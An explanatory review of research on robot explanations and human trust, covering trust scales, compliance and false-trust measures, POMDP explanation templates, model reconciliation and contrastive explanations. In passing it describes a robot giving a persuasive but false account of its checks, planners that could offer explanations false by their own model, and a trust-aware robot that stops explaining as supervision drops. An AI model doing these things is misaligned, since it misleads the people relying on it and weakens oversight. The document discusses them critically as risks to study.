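# Do robots that explain their decisions earn trust? Explanation in human-robot collaboration and the evidence on its effects

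## What explanation and trust mean here, and how they are measured

In human-robot collaboration, a person and a robot work together, each depending on the other for part of the task. For example, a mechanical arm hands parts to an assembler, a domestic robot fetches and carries, or a scouting robot scans a building before a person goes in. Such robots often choose their own actions, and their partners cannot see how. Explainable robotics tries to address this through explanations, which are information a robot gives a person about why it chose, or will choose, an action. Many researchers hope that explanations will help people trust robots more appropriately and that teams will work better as a result.

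The experiments in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) used an online simulation in which a person and a scout robot search eight buildings in a foreign town. The robot goes into each building first and declares it safe or dangerous, based on readings from a sensor for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, a camera that can detect gunmen, and a microphone. Its partner must then decide whether to wear protective gear, which takes about half a minute to put on and another half a minute to take off. Entering a dangerous building without the gear is fatal. When the robot declares the doctor's office safe, for example, it may give no further information, or it may add that it is 67% confident or that its camera has picked up no gunmen.

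Designers who add such a sentence expect it to start a chain of effects. The explanation should help the partner understand how the robot reached its decision. That understanding should adjust the partner's trust, which should guide how far the partner relies on the robot, and better-placed reliance should make the team safer or faster.

Any link in this chain can fail. The partner may ignore the explanation, or may feel better informed without having learned much, since a confidence figure doesn't show which sensor the robot depended on. Better understanding may not raise trust, and sometimes it should lower it, as when the partner learns that the camera misses gunmen. A partner who trusts the robot may still not rely on it, because someone in no hurry loses little by wearing the gear every time. And if the robot is wrong about this particular building, a partner who relies on it dies, however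 sensible the explanation sounded. An experiment that measures one link therefore gives only weak evidence about the next.

### Faithful, correct and persuasive explanations

A robot's explanations answer people's questions, which Sakai and Nagai (2021) sort into "what", "how" and "why" in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*. In their example, a household robot sent for a cold fizzy drink heads for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. Asked "What are you doing?", it answers that it is fetching a drink from the pantry. Asked "How will that work?", since pantry drinks are warm, it answers that it will pour the drink over ice. It can answer "Why?" with a cause (your younger brother drank the cold one this morning) or a purpose (you will want a cold one when you go out later). Sakai and Nagai consider the "why" questions probably the hardest and most important, and these are the ones that matter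 for the scout's partner. They also note that people use explanations to persuade and distract as well as to pass on knowledge.

That makes it necessary to keep three properties apart.

A faithful explanation reports what produced the robot's decision. If the scout declares a café safe because nothing in its camera image looked like a weapon, and gives that as its reason, the explanation is faithful.

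A correct explanation makes only true claims about the world. Suppose the scout reports that nobody in the café is armed, and this is true. The explanation is correct even if the scout's verdict came from a crude rule that marks every café as safe, but then it is not faithful. An explanation can also be faithful but incorrect, as when a broken camera produces an empty image and the scout truthfully gives that image as its reason while two gunmen sit at a table.

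A persuasive explanation makes the partner more likely to accept the robot's decision, whether or not the explanation is faithful or correct. For example, "I have checked every room twice" may be very persuasive to a nervous partner, even if the robot has not done so.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) contrast persuasive explanations with informative ones in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, a study of language models rather than robots. An informative explanation helps a person tell the machine's right answers from its wrong ones. An explanation that is faithful to the machine's reasoning can help with this even when its content is incorrect. Wang and colleagues describe a robot telling its partner that its camera shows no sign of danger but its microphone has picked up an unfriendly conversation. Even if the robot concludes that the building is safe, the conflicting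 readings give the partner a reason to put on protective gear. Over several buildings, the partner might also work out which sensor is at fault. A bare statement of confidence could prompt the same caution, but it would not help identify the faulty sensor.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how people deal with autopilots, process controllers and similar systems, gives the definition most relevant to machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". The scout's partner is in such a situation, because the inside of the building is unknown and a mistake is fatal. Where nothing is at stake, an experimenter may be measuring something milder, such as agreement or politeness. Palod and colleagues guarded against this by paying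 participants 25 cents for each of the machine's answers that they correctly judged.

An older definition, from research on organisations, ties trust more closely to action. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another party". Someone who trusts in this sense expects the other party to do something that matters to them, and accepts the risk whether or not they can watch or control what it does. The definition covers only trust in a party that seems to act with a will of its own, so applying it to a robot extends it. This extension is common, and Lee and See argue that people respond to technology in social ways.

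Whether trust is an attitude or a willingness, it is not a behaviour, and this matters for measurement. Lee and See borrow a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude in this framework, and reliance is the behaviour. An operator may trust a machine but not switch it on, because there is no time or because it isn't worth the effort. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also change what people do without changing their trust.

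People can also act as if they trusted someone when they don't. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who cooperates with a colleague he does not trust, because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm. Similarly, a soldier ordered to follow the scout's verdicts will follow them with or without trust. Predictability is not enough for trust either. A boss who reliably punishes whoever brings bad news is predictable, and for that reason nobody makes himself vulnerable by bringing any.

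Trust is in the person, while trustworthiness is a property of the robot. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (Mazzola, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes trustworthiness as the property that makes an agent a well-placed target for trust. Mayer and colleagues, as summarised by Lee and See, divide it into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is the skills and competencies that let the trusted party get results in a domain. Benevolence is the extent to which its motives align with those of the person who trusts it. Integrity is the degree to which it keeps to principles that this person finds acceptable.

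For the scout, ability means good sensors and sound reasoning from their readings. In the simulation, benevolence corresponds to the weight the robot's planner gives to its partner's health relative to the time the mission takes. If a programmer lowers that weight, the robot may let its partner walk into danger to finish sooner. Integrity might mean that the robot applies the same standard of evidence at the last building as at the first, even when the mission is running late.

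Lee and See prefer three terms that fit machines better: performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (Sanneman and Shah, 2020) gives examples of what a factory robot could tell a co-worker about each. The robot could say that it places items correctly 90% of the time (performance), that it decides what to move from a pre-programmed schedule (process), and that it can lift parts of up to 10 kg but cannot sense whether someone is standing in its workspace (purpose). A co-worker who knew only the 90% figure could trust the robot's placing accurately but still get hurt by stepping into its workspace.

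Reliance is any behaviour by which a person depends on the robot, including leaving it to work unwatched. Compliance is narrower and means the share of the robot's recommendations that the person follows.

Trust is calibrated when it matches the robot's reliability. Overtrust is trust that exceeds that reliability. Lee and See call too little trust distrust, while other researchers call it undertrust. Overtrust leads to misuse. One of Lee and See's cases is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene while a faulty navigation system let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

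Calibration involves more than getting the overall level of trust right. Lee and See add resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity, which is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A partner with high functional specificity would believe the scout about chemicals but doubt it about gunmen. With high temporal specificity, the same partner would trust the camera less at dusk. Sanneman and Shah give the example of a semi-autonomous vehicle trained on plenty of highway data but little from city streets. A driver with one moderate level of trust for the whole car would watch it too closely on the highway and not closely enough in town. Explanations of single decisions bear most directly on this fine-grained trust. For the overall level, an honest figure for the robot's average reliability may be enough.

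### Trust scales and satisfaction ratings

Researchers most often measure trust in a robot by asking people about it, and they have written many questionnaires to measure this reported trust. In K. E. Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale-HRI (HRI stands for human-robot interaction), people estimate what percentage of the time a robot will, for example, be "reliable" or "dependable", "malfunction", or "tell the truth". The full version has 40 items. The short version nominally has 14, although the HRI Scale Database's entry *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024) identifies only 11 of them in Schaefer's chapter.

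This scale has a weakness when used to study explanation, because three of those 11 items concern communication: whether the robot will provide feedback, provide appropriate information and communicate with people. A robot that explains itself does more of all three by definition. If each of those ratings rose by 40 points and the other eight stayed the same, the average would rise by about 11 points, even though the person's view of the robot's dependability had not changed. The full version adds "clearly communicate", "openly communicate" and "warn people of potential risks". Experimenters who use this scale to compare an explaining robot with a silent one should look at the items separately before reporting a gain in trust.

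Some of the other items fit many robots badly. Respondents who are required to give a number will estimate what percentage of the time a warehouse arm will be "conscious" or will know friend from foe, even though this is hard to judge.

The HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue of questionnaires, also rates how well each scale's development is documented. Schaefer's scale meets four of 13 criteria, or 31%. Among other gaps, the chapter doesn't define trust or report reliability, meaning how consistent the scores are. Other trust scales rate higher, with 62% for the Multidimensional Measure of Trust, 77% for the HRI Trust Scale and 85% for a ten-item scale for industrial robots. The ratings cover only documentation, so a poorly documented scale may still work. The items of the industrial scale were not publicly available, according to the database's entry *A Scale to Evaluate Trust in Industrial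 Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024).

The Multidimensional Measure of Trust, by Malle and Ullman, is more useful than its middling mark suggests. The database's entry *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) shows 16 items grouped into subscales, with separate ones for "reliable" and "capable". An explanation could make a robot seem more capable without making it seem more reliable, and a single total would hide that difference. Wang and colleagues also treated aspects of trust separately. They had participants answer adapted items on ability, benevolence and integrity on a scale from 1 to 7 after each of three missions, but analysed only the ability scores because their explanations concerned the robot's ability.

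Long questionnaires may not always be necessary to measure trust. *Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* (2022) compared two established scales with a single question in a simulated COVID-19 triage, and the single question detected changes in trust about as well. That result applies to distinct breaks in trust, but an explanation probably changes trust less than an outright error does, so a single question could miss its effect.

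A questionnaire of this kind cannot show by itself whether the trust is deserved. A rating of 6 out of 7 is reasonable for a scout that is nearly always right but too high for one with a broken camera. Averages over a whole session also don't show whether trust fell at the particular buildings where it should have fallen. Sanneman and Shah therefore object to treating higher trust as the goal, and recommend using a trust scale together with a measure of behaviour.

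Researchers also ask people what they think of the explanation itself. Robert Hoffman and colleagues wrote a satisfaction scale on which people rate, for example, whether an explanation was satisfying, detailed enough and complete. Such ratings are useful because people won't read explanations they find tedious or obscure, but they are weak evidence of whether the explanation improved anyone's judgement. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), satisfaction ratings barely differed between types of explanation for a language model's answers, while people recognised wrong answers as wrong only about half the time.

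Palod and colleagues showed people a language model's answers, half of which were wrong, to hard exam problems in science and mathematics. One group also saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it wrote before answering. When participants said the trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and 55.8% of their judgements were right. When they found the trace unhelpful, 66.7% of their judgements were right. Palod and colleagues do not take this as a case for bad explanations, because most of the answers that came with unhelpful traces were wrong, so distrusting them was usually correct. But choosing the traces rated most helpful would have meant choosing the ones that people believed too readily.

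### What people do

Behavioural measures don't depend on what people are willing to report on a questionnaire. Wang and colleagues used the simulation's logs to calculate compliance, which they defined as the share of the partner's decisions that matched the robot's recommendation. This measure is easy to record and compare across experiments.

However, a person's choice can match the robot's advice without being influenced by it. A partner who would have put the gear on anyway, because the building looks unsafe, still counts as compliant when the robot calls it dangerous. One remedy is to have people decide first, then show them the machine's suggestion and record whether they switch. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) used this method with an AI adviser and sorted the outcomes by who was right. Switching from a wrong choice to a right suggestion shows warranted trust,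 switching to a wrong suggestion shows overtrust, and keeping a wrong choice despite a right suggestion shows undertrust. People switched 48% of the time when the AI was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad. A plain compliance rate would have merged the two figures. The method is slower, and it changes the situation slightly, because people who have already committed to a choice may defend it.

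A robot that acts by itself may make no recommendations for people to accept, so experimenters count takeovers, when a human supervisor seizes control, and handovers, when the supervisor gives it back. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that treated takeovers as signs of distrust and handovers as signs of trust. They also describe a measure by Freedy and colleagues, who scored each decision to give the robot control by its expected value, given how the robot had behaved so far and how risky it was to let it act. Unlike a count, this measure can distinguish a sensible takeover, such as one just before a collision, from an unnecessary one. Motives are still hard to infer from these actions. People also take over because they are bored or enjoy driving, and people who have stopped paying attention do not take over at all.

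Neglect tolerance offers another way to measure trust in robots that run for long periods. It is the length of time a person can leave the robot alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. This describes the robot and the task, so to learn about trust, an experimenter has to compare it with how long people actually leave the robot alone. If a robot can run safely for ten minutes, a supervisor who checks it every minute trusts it too little, and one who checks every half hour trusts it too much. The comparison roughly shows how well trust is calibrated over time, but not whether the person was right to believe any particular statement. It is also misleading when other duties, rather than trust, determine how often the person checks.

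All these measures concern trust and reliance. An experimenter can test understanding, which comes before both, by showing someone a new situation and asking what the robot will do next. This is a harder test than asking people whether they understand. Wang and colleagues only asked, with items such as "I understand the robot's decision-making process", and they list this among the limitations of their study. They suggest letting participants choose between a chemical protection suit and body armour, since someone who understands that the camera is the faulty part will take the armour.

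A person who correctly predicts what a robot will say may not understand its reasons or know whether it is right. People can learn that the scout robot always calls cafés safe without knowing why it does so or whether a particular café is safe.

The last measure is correct decisions, the share of all the partner's choices that suit the actual state of the building. It comes closest to what the team wants, and a numerical example is the easiest way to show how it relates to compliance.

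### Sixty recommendations

In a hypothetical task, a robot gives its partner 60 recommendations, each either "safe" or "dangerous". Fifty are right and ten are wrong. The partner accepts or rejects each one, and decides correctly by accepting a right recommendation or rejecting a wrong one. Palod and colleagues define the false trust rate as the number of wrong recommendations the partner accepts divided by the total number the partner accepts.

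This example compares three versions of the robot, using invented figures. The first gives no explanations. The second gives explanations that are merely persuasive, and the partner accepts everything. The third gives informative explanations, which help the partner spot most of the errors.

| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 50) | 45 | 50 | 48 |
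| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 10) | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Compliance | 83% | 100% | 83% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 83% | 93% |
| False trust rate | 10% | 17% | 4% |

The persuasive explanation left the number of correct decisions at 50 and doubled the number of wrong recommendations the partner accepted. The informative explanation added six correct decisions by shifting acceptances from wrong recommendations to right ones, so the total number of acceptances stayed at 50. An experimenter who recorded only compliance would therefore conclude that the persuasive explanation worked and that the informative one did nothing.

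Compliance doesn't show whether a partner accepts the right recommendations. If the robot is right in 50 of 60 cases and the partner accepts 50 recommendations, compliance and accuracy are both 83%, which can look like perfect calibration. If the accepted recommendations included all ten wrong ones, only 67% of the partner's decisions would be correct. Accepting 50 at random would give about 72%, and accepting exactly the 50 right ones would give 100%. In Lee and See's terms, the partner's average level of trust fits the robot in all three cases, but the resolution ranges from worse than chance to perfect.

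In real data, compliance and correct decisions often rise and fall together, mostly because both measures count the right recommendations that the partner accepts. They differ only on wrong recommendations, where compliance counts those accepted and correct decisions count those rejected, so the gap between them can never exceed the robot's error rate. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of .957 between the two measures and attribute it to the rarity of the robot's errors, which they put at 16.7%. In addition, 74 of the 140 people in their analysis worked with a robot that never erred, so their two scores were identical. Such a high correlation means that the experiment gave people few chances to show sound judgement, not that compliance is a good measure of it.

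The share of correct decisions is also an incomplete measure, because it counts all mistakes equally and few teams would. In the table, it is 83% both with no explanation and with the persuasive explanation. Suppose that the ten wrong recommendations are all "safe" verdicts on dangerous buildings, the kind of error the faulty scout makes, and that the five right ones the partner rejects are "safe" verdicts on safe buildings. Without explanations, the partner enters five dangerous buildings unprotected and wastes about five minutes on unnecessary gear. With the persuasive explanation, the partner wastes no time but enters ten dangerous buildings unprotected.

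The false trust rate does distinguish these cases, at 10% and 17%. It has the opposite weakness, because a partner can lower it by refusing recommendations. A partner who accepts only ten recommendations, all of them right, has a false trust rate of zero but makes only 20 correct decisions out of 60. Palod and colleagues make the same point about someone who judges every answer to be wrong, so they report accuracy alongside the rate.

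The paper's own results show how much the comparison can depend on the denominator. The false trust rate was 47.3% among participants who saw only the model's answers, the highest of any group, and 43.9% among those who also read an explanation arguing that the answer was correct. By this measure the one-sided explanation helped, although the paper's text describes such explanations as raising false trust. Dividing by the number of wrong answers instead reverses the order, because people with no explanation accepted 54.2% of the wrong answers and people with the one-sided explanation accepted 58.0%. Both calculations are correct, since the explanation increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but of right answers more. With 25 people in each group and four wrong answers per person, a gap of four points is too small to support a conclusion. Reporting the acceptance of right and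 wrong recommendations separately avoids the ambiguity, and compliance, correct decisions and the false trust rate can all be calculated from those two figures and the robot's error rate.

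## Explanations built from a robot's planner

Some robots plan by computing which actions lead to the best outcome under a model of the task, written in terms such as "gunman in the café" or "north corridor blocked". Such a robot can explain a decision by listing the facts, probabilities and costs that went into it, because a programmer has already named them.

### A sentence for each part of the model

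The scout robot built by Wang and colleagues plans with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model for choosing actions when the robot has only uncertain observations of the state of the world. A POMDP has six parts: states (S), actions (A), transition probabilities (P), observations (Ω), observation probabilities (O) and rewards (R). Wang and colleagues wrote a sentence template for each part, and their software fills in the building and the numbers.

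| Part | What it holds for the scout | Example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| S, states | Facts about the town, some of them hidden, such as whether a building contains chemicals | "I am 67% confident about this assessment." |
| A, actions | Moving to a building, and declaring it safe or dangerous | "I think the doctor's office is safe." |
| P, transition probabilities | How likely each action is to lead to each new state, such as an injured partner | "There is a 33% probability that you will be injured" |
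| Ω, observations | The readings that the sensors can give | "My sensors have detected traces of dangerous chemicals." |
| O, observation function | How likely each reading is in each state, including misses and false alarms | "My image processing will fail to detect armed gunmen 30% of the time." |
| R, reward | How good each state is, given the partner's health, the buildings searched and the time used | "The protective gear will slow you down a little." |

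Because part of the state is hidden, the sentence for S gives the robot's belief, a probability it computes from its readings. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that probability and confidence differ, and use probability to approximate confidence. The method is not specific to scouting, so the same software could generate explanations for another POMDP robot once someone had supplied the wording.

A designer still has to choose among the sentences, because a robot that said all six at every building would waste its partner's time. In the experiment, each robot that gave explanations added only the S sentence or only the Ω sentences to its verdict. Either addition raised people's trust in a robot with a faulty camera.

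### A worked example with a dead camera

Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of the buildings in the town contain a gunman. In the robot's model, its camera misses 30% of gunmen and raises a false alarm in 5% of the buildings that have none. The robot scans a café, and the camera detects no gunman.

The robot first updates its belief about whether a gunman is there. The probability that a gunman is there and the camera misses him is 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06. The probability that there is no gunman and the camera correctly reports nothing is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. Once the camera has reported nothing, the chance of a gunman is therefore 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.76), or 7.3%.

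Next the robot compares the two possible declarations. Its reward function counts an injury as a loss of 600 seconds, and putting on and taking off the gear as a loss of 60 seconds. In this example the gear always prevents injury, so the expected loss with it is 60 seconds. The expected loss without it is 0.073 × 600 = 44 seconds. Because this is lower, the robot declares the café safe and adds that it is 93% confident.

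Now suppose the camera is broken. It reports nothing in any building, so its silence carries no information and the chance of a gunman is still 20%. The expected loss without gear is 120 seconds, twice the time lost by wearing it, so the robot's advice is wrong. The explanation is still faithful, because the robot did arrive at 93% and base its advice on that figure. But it is incorrect, since the café is only 80% likely to be safe.

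The model's only mistake is the camera's miss rate, which should be 100% instead of 30%. The sentence for Ω, "My camera has detected no gunmen", is true, and a partner who has seen the camera hit a door frame can discount it. The sentence for O states the false assumption, so a technician could test it. It would also help to say how much the recommendation depends on that assumption. The robot would recommend the gear if it believed the camera missed more than about 42% of gunmen, but none of the six templates reports such a threshold.

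A second sensor can give some warning. Suppose the microphone picks up an unfriendly conversation, which the robot expects to hear in 40% of buildings with a gunman and 30% of those without. Its estimate of the danger rises from 7.3% to 9.5%. The expected loss is now 57 seconds, so the robot still says "safe", but its confidence drops to 90%. Wang and colleagues expected the robot with the faulty camera to be less confident on some of the occasions when it was wrong, because readings from its working sensors would conflict with the camera's. They suggest that a partner might learn to ignore verdicts below, say, 75% confidence. A partner who followed that rule here would still walk in unprotected, although the true chance of a gunman is now 25%.

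### Model reconciliation

The templates ignore what the partner already believes. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, call such an explanation a soliloquy. They argue that a robot's plan puzzles people when their model of the task differs from the robot's. The robot should therefore explain its plan by correcting the relevant differences, a process they call model reconciliation.

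Their definition uses classical planning, in which a model M consists of a starting state, a goal, and a set of actions with preconditions, effects and costs. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, and it is infinite if the plan fails to reach the goal. C\*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan that reaches the goal. The robot's plan π\* is optimal in the robot's own model Mᴿ, so C(π\*, Mᴿ) = C\*(Mᴿ). The plan needs explaining when it is not optimal in the person's model Mᴴ, that is, when C(π\*, Mᴴ) > C\*(Mᴴ).

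The software represents both models as sets of short statements, such as "moving requires a tucked arm". An explanation is a set of edits to the person's model. Each edit adds a statement from the robot's model or removes one that the robot's model lacks. The explanation is complete if the edited model M′ satisfies C(π\*, M′) = C\*(M′). The smallest set of edits that achieves this is a minimally complete explanation.

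For example, a robot has to carry a radio to a trapped worker. On its supervisor's map, the north corridor takes three minutes and the south corridor eight, yet the robot goes south. The robot's map shows that rubble blocks the north corridor and a storeroom door, but the supervisor's map doesn't. The robot could report both differences, but the storeroom doesn't affect the route. If it reported only differences that concern actions in its plan, it would have nothing to report, because the maps agree about the south corridor. The minimally complete explanation is "The north corridor is blocked." With that correction, the south corridor is the fastest route on the supervisor's map too.

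A short explanation can stop justifying a robot's plan when the person learns more about the robot. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of Fetch, a mobile robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives. Someone who doesn't know this will wonder why the robot tucks its arm before carrying a block across the room, and "moving requires a tucked arm" is enough to explain it. If the same person later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, the plan looks wrong again, because it has no separate step for lowering the torso. The person still doesn't know that tucking the arm also lowers the torso. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a longer kind of explanation, the minimally monotonic explanation, which stays valid whatever else the person learns about the robot's model.

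Finding the smallest explanation can take a long time. The algorithm tries edits to the person's model, one at a time and in combination, and checks after each whether the robot's plan has become optimal. With ten differences there are 1,024 possible models. On one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten. In block-stacking problems with ten differences, the smallest explanation needed only two or three edits, while in delivery problems with five differences it needed four or all five.

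Even a minimal explanation may not be the best one for the listener. Several sets of edits can be equally small, and people value some of these equivalent explanations more than others, according to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey of the field.

The method also selects statements for their effect on the listener, since the search stops as soon as the plan looks optimal to that person. To keep the explanation honest, every edit must agree with the robot's own model. Chakraborti and colleagues note that without this rule a planner could offer explanations that are false according to that model. The rule does not guard against errors in the model itself. If the robot has wrongly marked the north corridor as blocked, model reconciliation copies the error onto the supervisor's map.

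### The search-and-rescue study

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation - An Empirical Study*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea with people in a mock search-and-rescue mission. A robot inside a damaged building had an up-to-date map, and a commander outside had an old one.

In the first of two studies, participants played the robot, and each justified 12 routes by marking corrections on a teammate's outdated map. Twelve people had no limit on length, and most of their explanations gave every difference between the maps. Another ten were told to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. This shows that people can find such explanations when asked, but not that they prefer them. Participants were also more convinced that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added written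 comments. Some of these compared the route's cost with that of an alternative, a comparison that a list of corrections leaves the listener to work out.

In the second study, 27 people played the commander. They saw the robot's route on their own map and had to decide whether it was the best route or merely one that worked. They gained 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. Someone who meant to answer would therefore gain on average from requesting an explanation if it raised their chance of being right by more than about seven percentage points. The robot's explanation might list all the differences, only those involving actions in its plan, or the minimal set.

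Most people who asked for an explanation then judged the route correctly. They also tended to notice when an explanation showed that a route would work but not that it was the best. Most participants found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

These results are good evidence that people can use map corrections to evaluate a plan. They are much weaker evidence about trust, because every participant could ask for explanations, leaving no group without them for comparison. The robot's map was also always right. Participants were warned of a 400-point penalty for accepting a route that could not be completed, but there were no such routes. Someone who believed everything the robot said would have done well, so the study cannot show whether these explanations help people notice when the robot is wrong.

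A robot can also avoid explaining itself by taking the route its partner expects. On average, the robot's best plans in this study cost 5.5 units and needed 2.5 corrections, compromise plans cost 8.5 and needed one, and the plans people expected cost 16 and needed none. On these averages, the best plan with its explanation has the lowest total cost if communicating each correction costs less than 2 units. The compromise plan has the lowest total between 2 and 7.5 units, and the expected plan does above 7.5.

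*Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma and colleagues, 2023) adds the supervisor's trust to this calculation. While trust is low, the supervisor is likely to watch and interrupt, so the robot explains its plans or follows the ones the supervisor expects. Once trust is high and the supervisor watches less, the robot can switch to the plans that take the least effort, without explaining them. The paper explicitly assumes that the robot's model is correct. If the model is wrong, the supervisor watches less closely just as the robot stops giving reasons that someone could check.

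### When the robot doesn't know what the person believes

All of this requires the robot to have the person's model, which Chakraborti and colleagues assumed it did. In the search-and-rescue game that model was the old map, but robots usually aren't given a record of what a person believes. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a variant that computes a single explanation that works for several models the person might have.

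*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that does not need a stored model of its user. A language model works out from the user's question where the user and the robot disagree. If the user asks why the arm cannot pour into the green mug, the software identifies the object and the action in the question and looks for them in the robot's records. It checks whether the records include this kind of object, whether the action is available, whether the robot has located the mug, and whether a precondition is unmet. The arm might answer that it cannot pour because it isn't holding a bottle.

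The user can also correct the robot. If the robot says that the microwave is closed, the user can reply, "But the microwave is open!", and the software changes the robot's record of the scene. A partner could do the same if the robot had wrongly recorded the corridor as blocked. But the software accepts corrections without checking them, so a mistaken user can add an error to the record.

### Why this rather than that?

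A person's question often includes the expectation that the robot needs to address. "Why did you take the south corridor rather than the ramp?" is a contrastive question. It includes both what the robot did and the alternative the person had in mind, which researchers call the foil.

A planner can explain why it didn't choose an alternative by trying it out. The method in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) adds the alternative to the planning problem as a constraint, such as "use the ramp". The planner solves the restricted problem and compares the new plan with the original. If the ramp takes 11 minutes and the south corridor eight, the robot can give that difference as its explanation. If no plan satisfies the constraint, it can say that the ramp won't work. The method doesn't need a full model of the person's beliefs, but it answers only questions about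 specific decisions, which the review *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) calls local questions. It doesn't answer global questions, such as how the robot chooses routes in general.

The same idea applies to physical movement. A motion planner looks for a low-cost trajectory that breaks no constraints. The trajectory gives the position of the robot's body and joints at each moment. *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning* (Brandão, Canal and colleagues, 2021) presents two planners that accept an alternative trajectory from the user and explain why they did not choose it. In one simulated task, a robot reached for a handle from the side, and the user asked why it had not approached from the front. The suggested movement would have hit an object behind the robot. The planner found the nearest movement that avoided the collision, asked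 whether the user meant that one, and reported that its original movement had a lower cost.

Another of their examples shows that a planner's model may not contain the reason for its decision. A robot reached a shelf by one route around a table, and the user asked why it had not gone around the left side. The planner had run out of time: its limit was ten seconds, and it would have found the user's route with 30. Explaining that the robot's route was better would have been unfaithful, even with a perfect model of the table and shelf. An explanation based on the model is faithful only if the model determined the choice, rather than a shortcut in the search such as stopping early. Model reconciliation avoids this problem by assuming that the robot's plan is optimal, which motion planners often cannot guarantee.

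Brandão and colleagues showed four such explanations to 29 roboticists experienced in motion planning. Median satisfaction was 6 out of 7 for each, compared with 4 for their usual planners' explanations of failure. The roboticists rated a few worked examples against a general impression of their everyday tools, so the gap is weak evidence of how other users would respond. Several wanted more detail, for instance on why the route around the left took longer to find.

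### Full, contrastive and no explanation compared

Many software agents, called BDI agents, choose actions based on their beliefs, desires and intentions. A programmer gives such an agent a tree of goals. Some goals require every step below them, and others offer a choice among options, each with conditions. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) describes an agent that wants a coffee. It can go to the kitchen (which requires a staff card), use its colleague Ann's coffee machine, or buy one at a shop. It fetches its own staff card and goes to the kitchen.

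If someone asks why the agent fetched its own card, a full explanation has six parts. The agent wanted kitchen coffee, it had a card of its own, a staff card was available, Ann was out, it preferred its own card to a colleague's, and it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If they ask why it didn't borrow a card instead, most of this is irrelevant, because borrowing one would also have led to the kitchen. Winikoff's algorithm removes the reasons that the two options share and keeps only that the agent had its own card and preferred to use it. In 1,000 randomly generated goal trees, the median length of such contrastive explanations stayed roughly the same once full explanations exceeded ten parts, so the saving grew with the length of the full explanation.

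Winikoff then tested whether people benefit from the explanations. Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three situations for each. One group saw full explanations, another saw contrastive ones and a third saw none. Winikoff excluded 30 of the 161 responses for failed attention checks and 27 for inconsistent answers about trust, leaving 104. The table gives the median trust on a five-point scale.

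| | Pancake robot | Rescue drone |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanation | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| No explanation | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| Full explanation | 3.0 or 3.17 | 3.17 or 3.0 |

The paper gives the two medians for full explanations in opposite orders in two passages, but the ranking is the same either way. Contrastive explanations produced significantly more trust than full ones for both machines (p = 0.009 and p = 0.042). Neither kind differed significantly from no explanation. In two of the six situations, people who saw a full explanation were significantly less sure that the machine had acted correctly than people who saw none.

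People preferred the shorter, contrastive explanation in two situations and the full one in two others, and had no significant preference in the remaining two. When the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, the contrastive explanation was "I did this because I have a spatula." That helps someone who expected the robot to toss the pancake, but not someone who wondered why it flipped the pancake at that moment. The full explanation included the fact that the first side was ready. Winikoff suggests that contrastive explanations fail when the software assumes the wrong foil (the alternative the user had in mind), and recommends letting users state their own.

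Another problem is that in two of the drone's three situations, the full explanation mentioned guiding a first responder when the drone was delivering supplies. The contrastive version left this out. Some of the lower trust in the drone may therefore reflect an apparent mistake rather than the length of the explanation, though the pancake robot's explanations had no such flaw. More importantly, both machines acted sensibly in every situation. The study shows that a long explanation can make people doubt a machine that is working properly, but it didn't test whether a contrastive explanation would help them notice a machine that is malfunctioning.

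### The need for a readable model

Every method in this section depends on a model that people can read, and even a planner's model may be hard to read in places. Besch and colleagues' robot stored a kitchen cabinet under the name "ikea_bagganas", after a product, and the language model sometimes misinterpreted the name as an Ikea bag. On questions about missing preconditions, the system gave correct explanations 78.8% of the time, and 92.4% after the researchers added a small dictionary of odd names. The test had only 33 conversations of this kind, so the gain is four or five more correct answers, and no user study has tested the system yet. A vision-language model given the camera image and the question, but not the robot's records, did considerably worse on every task.

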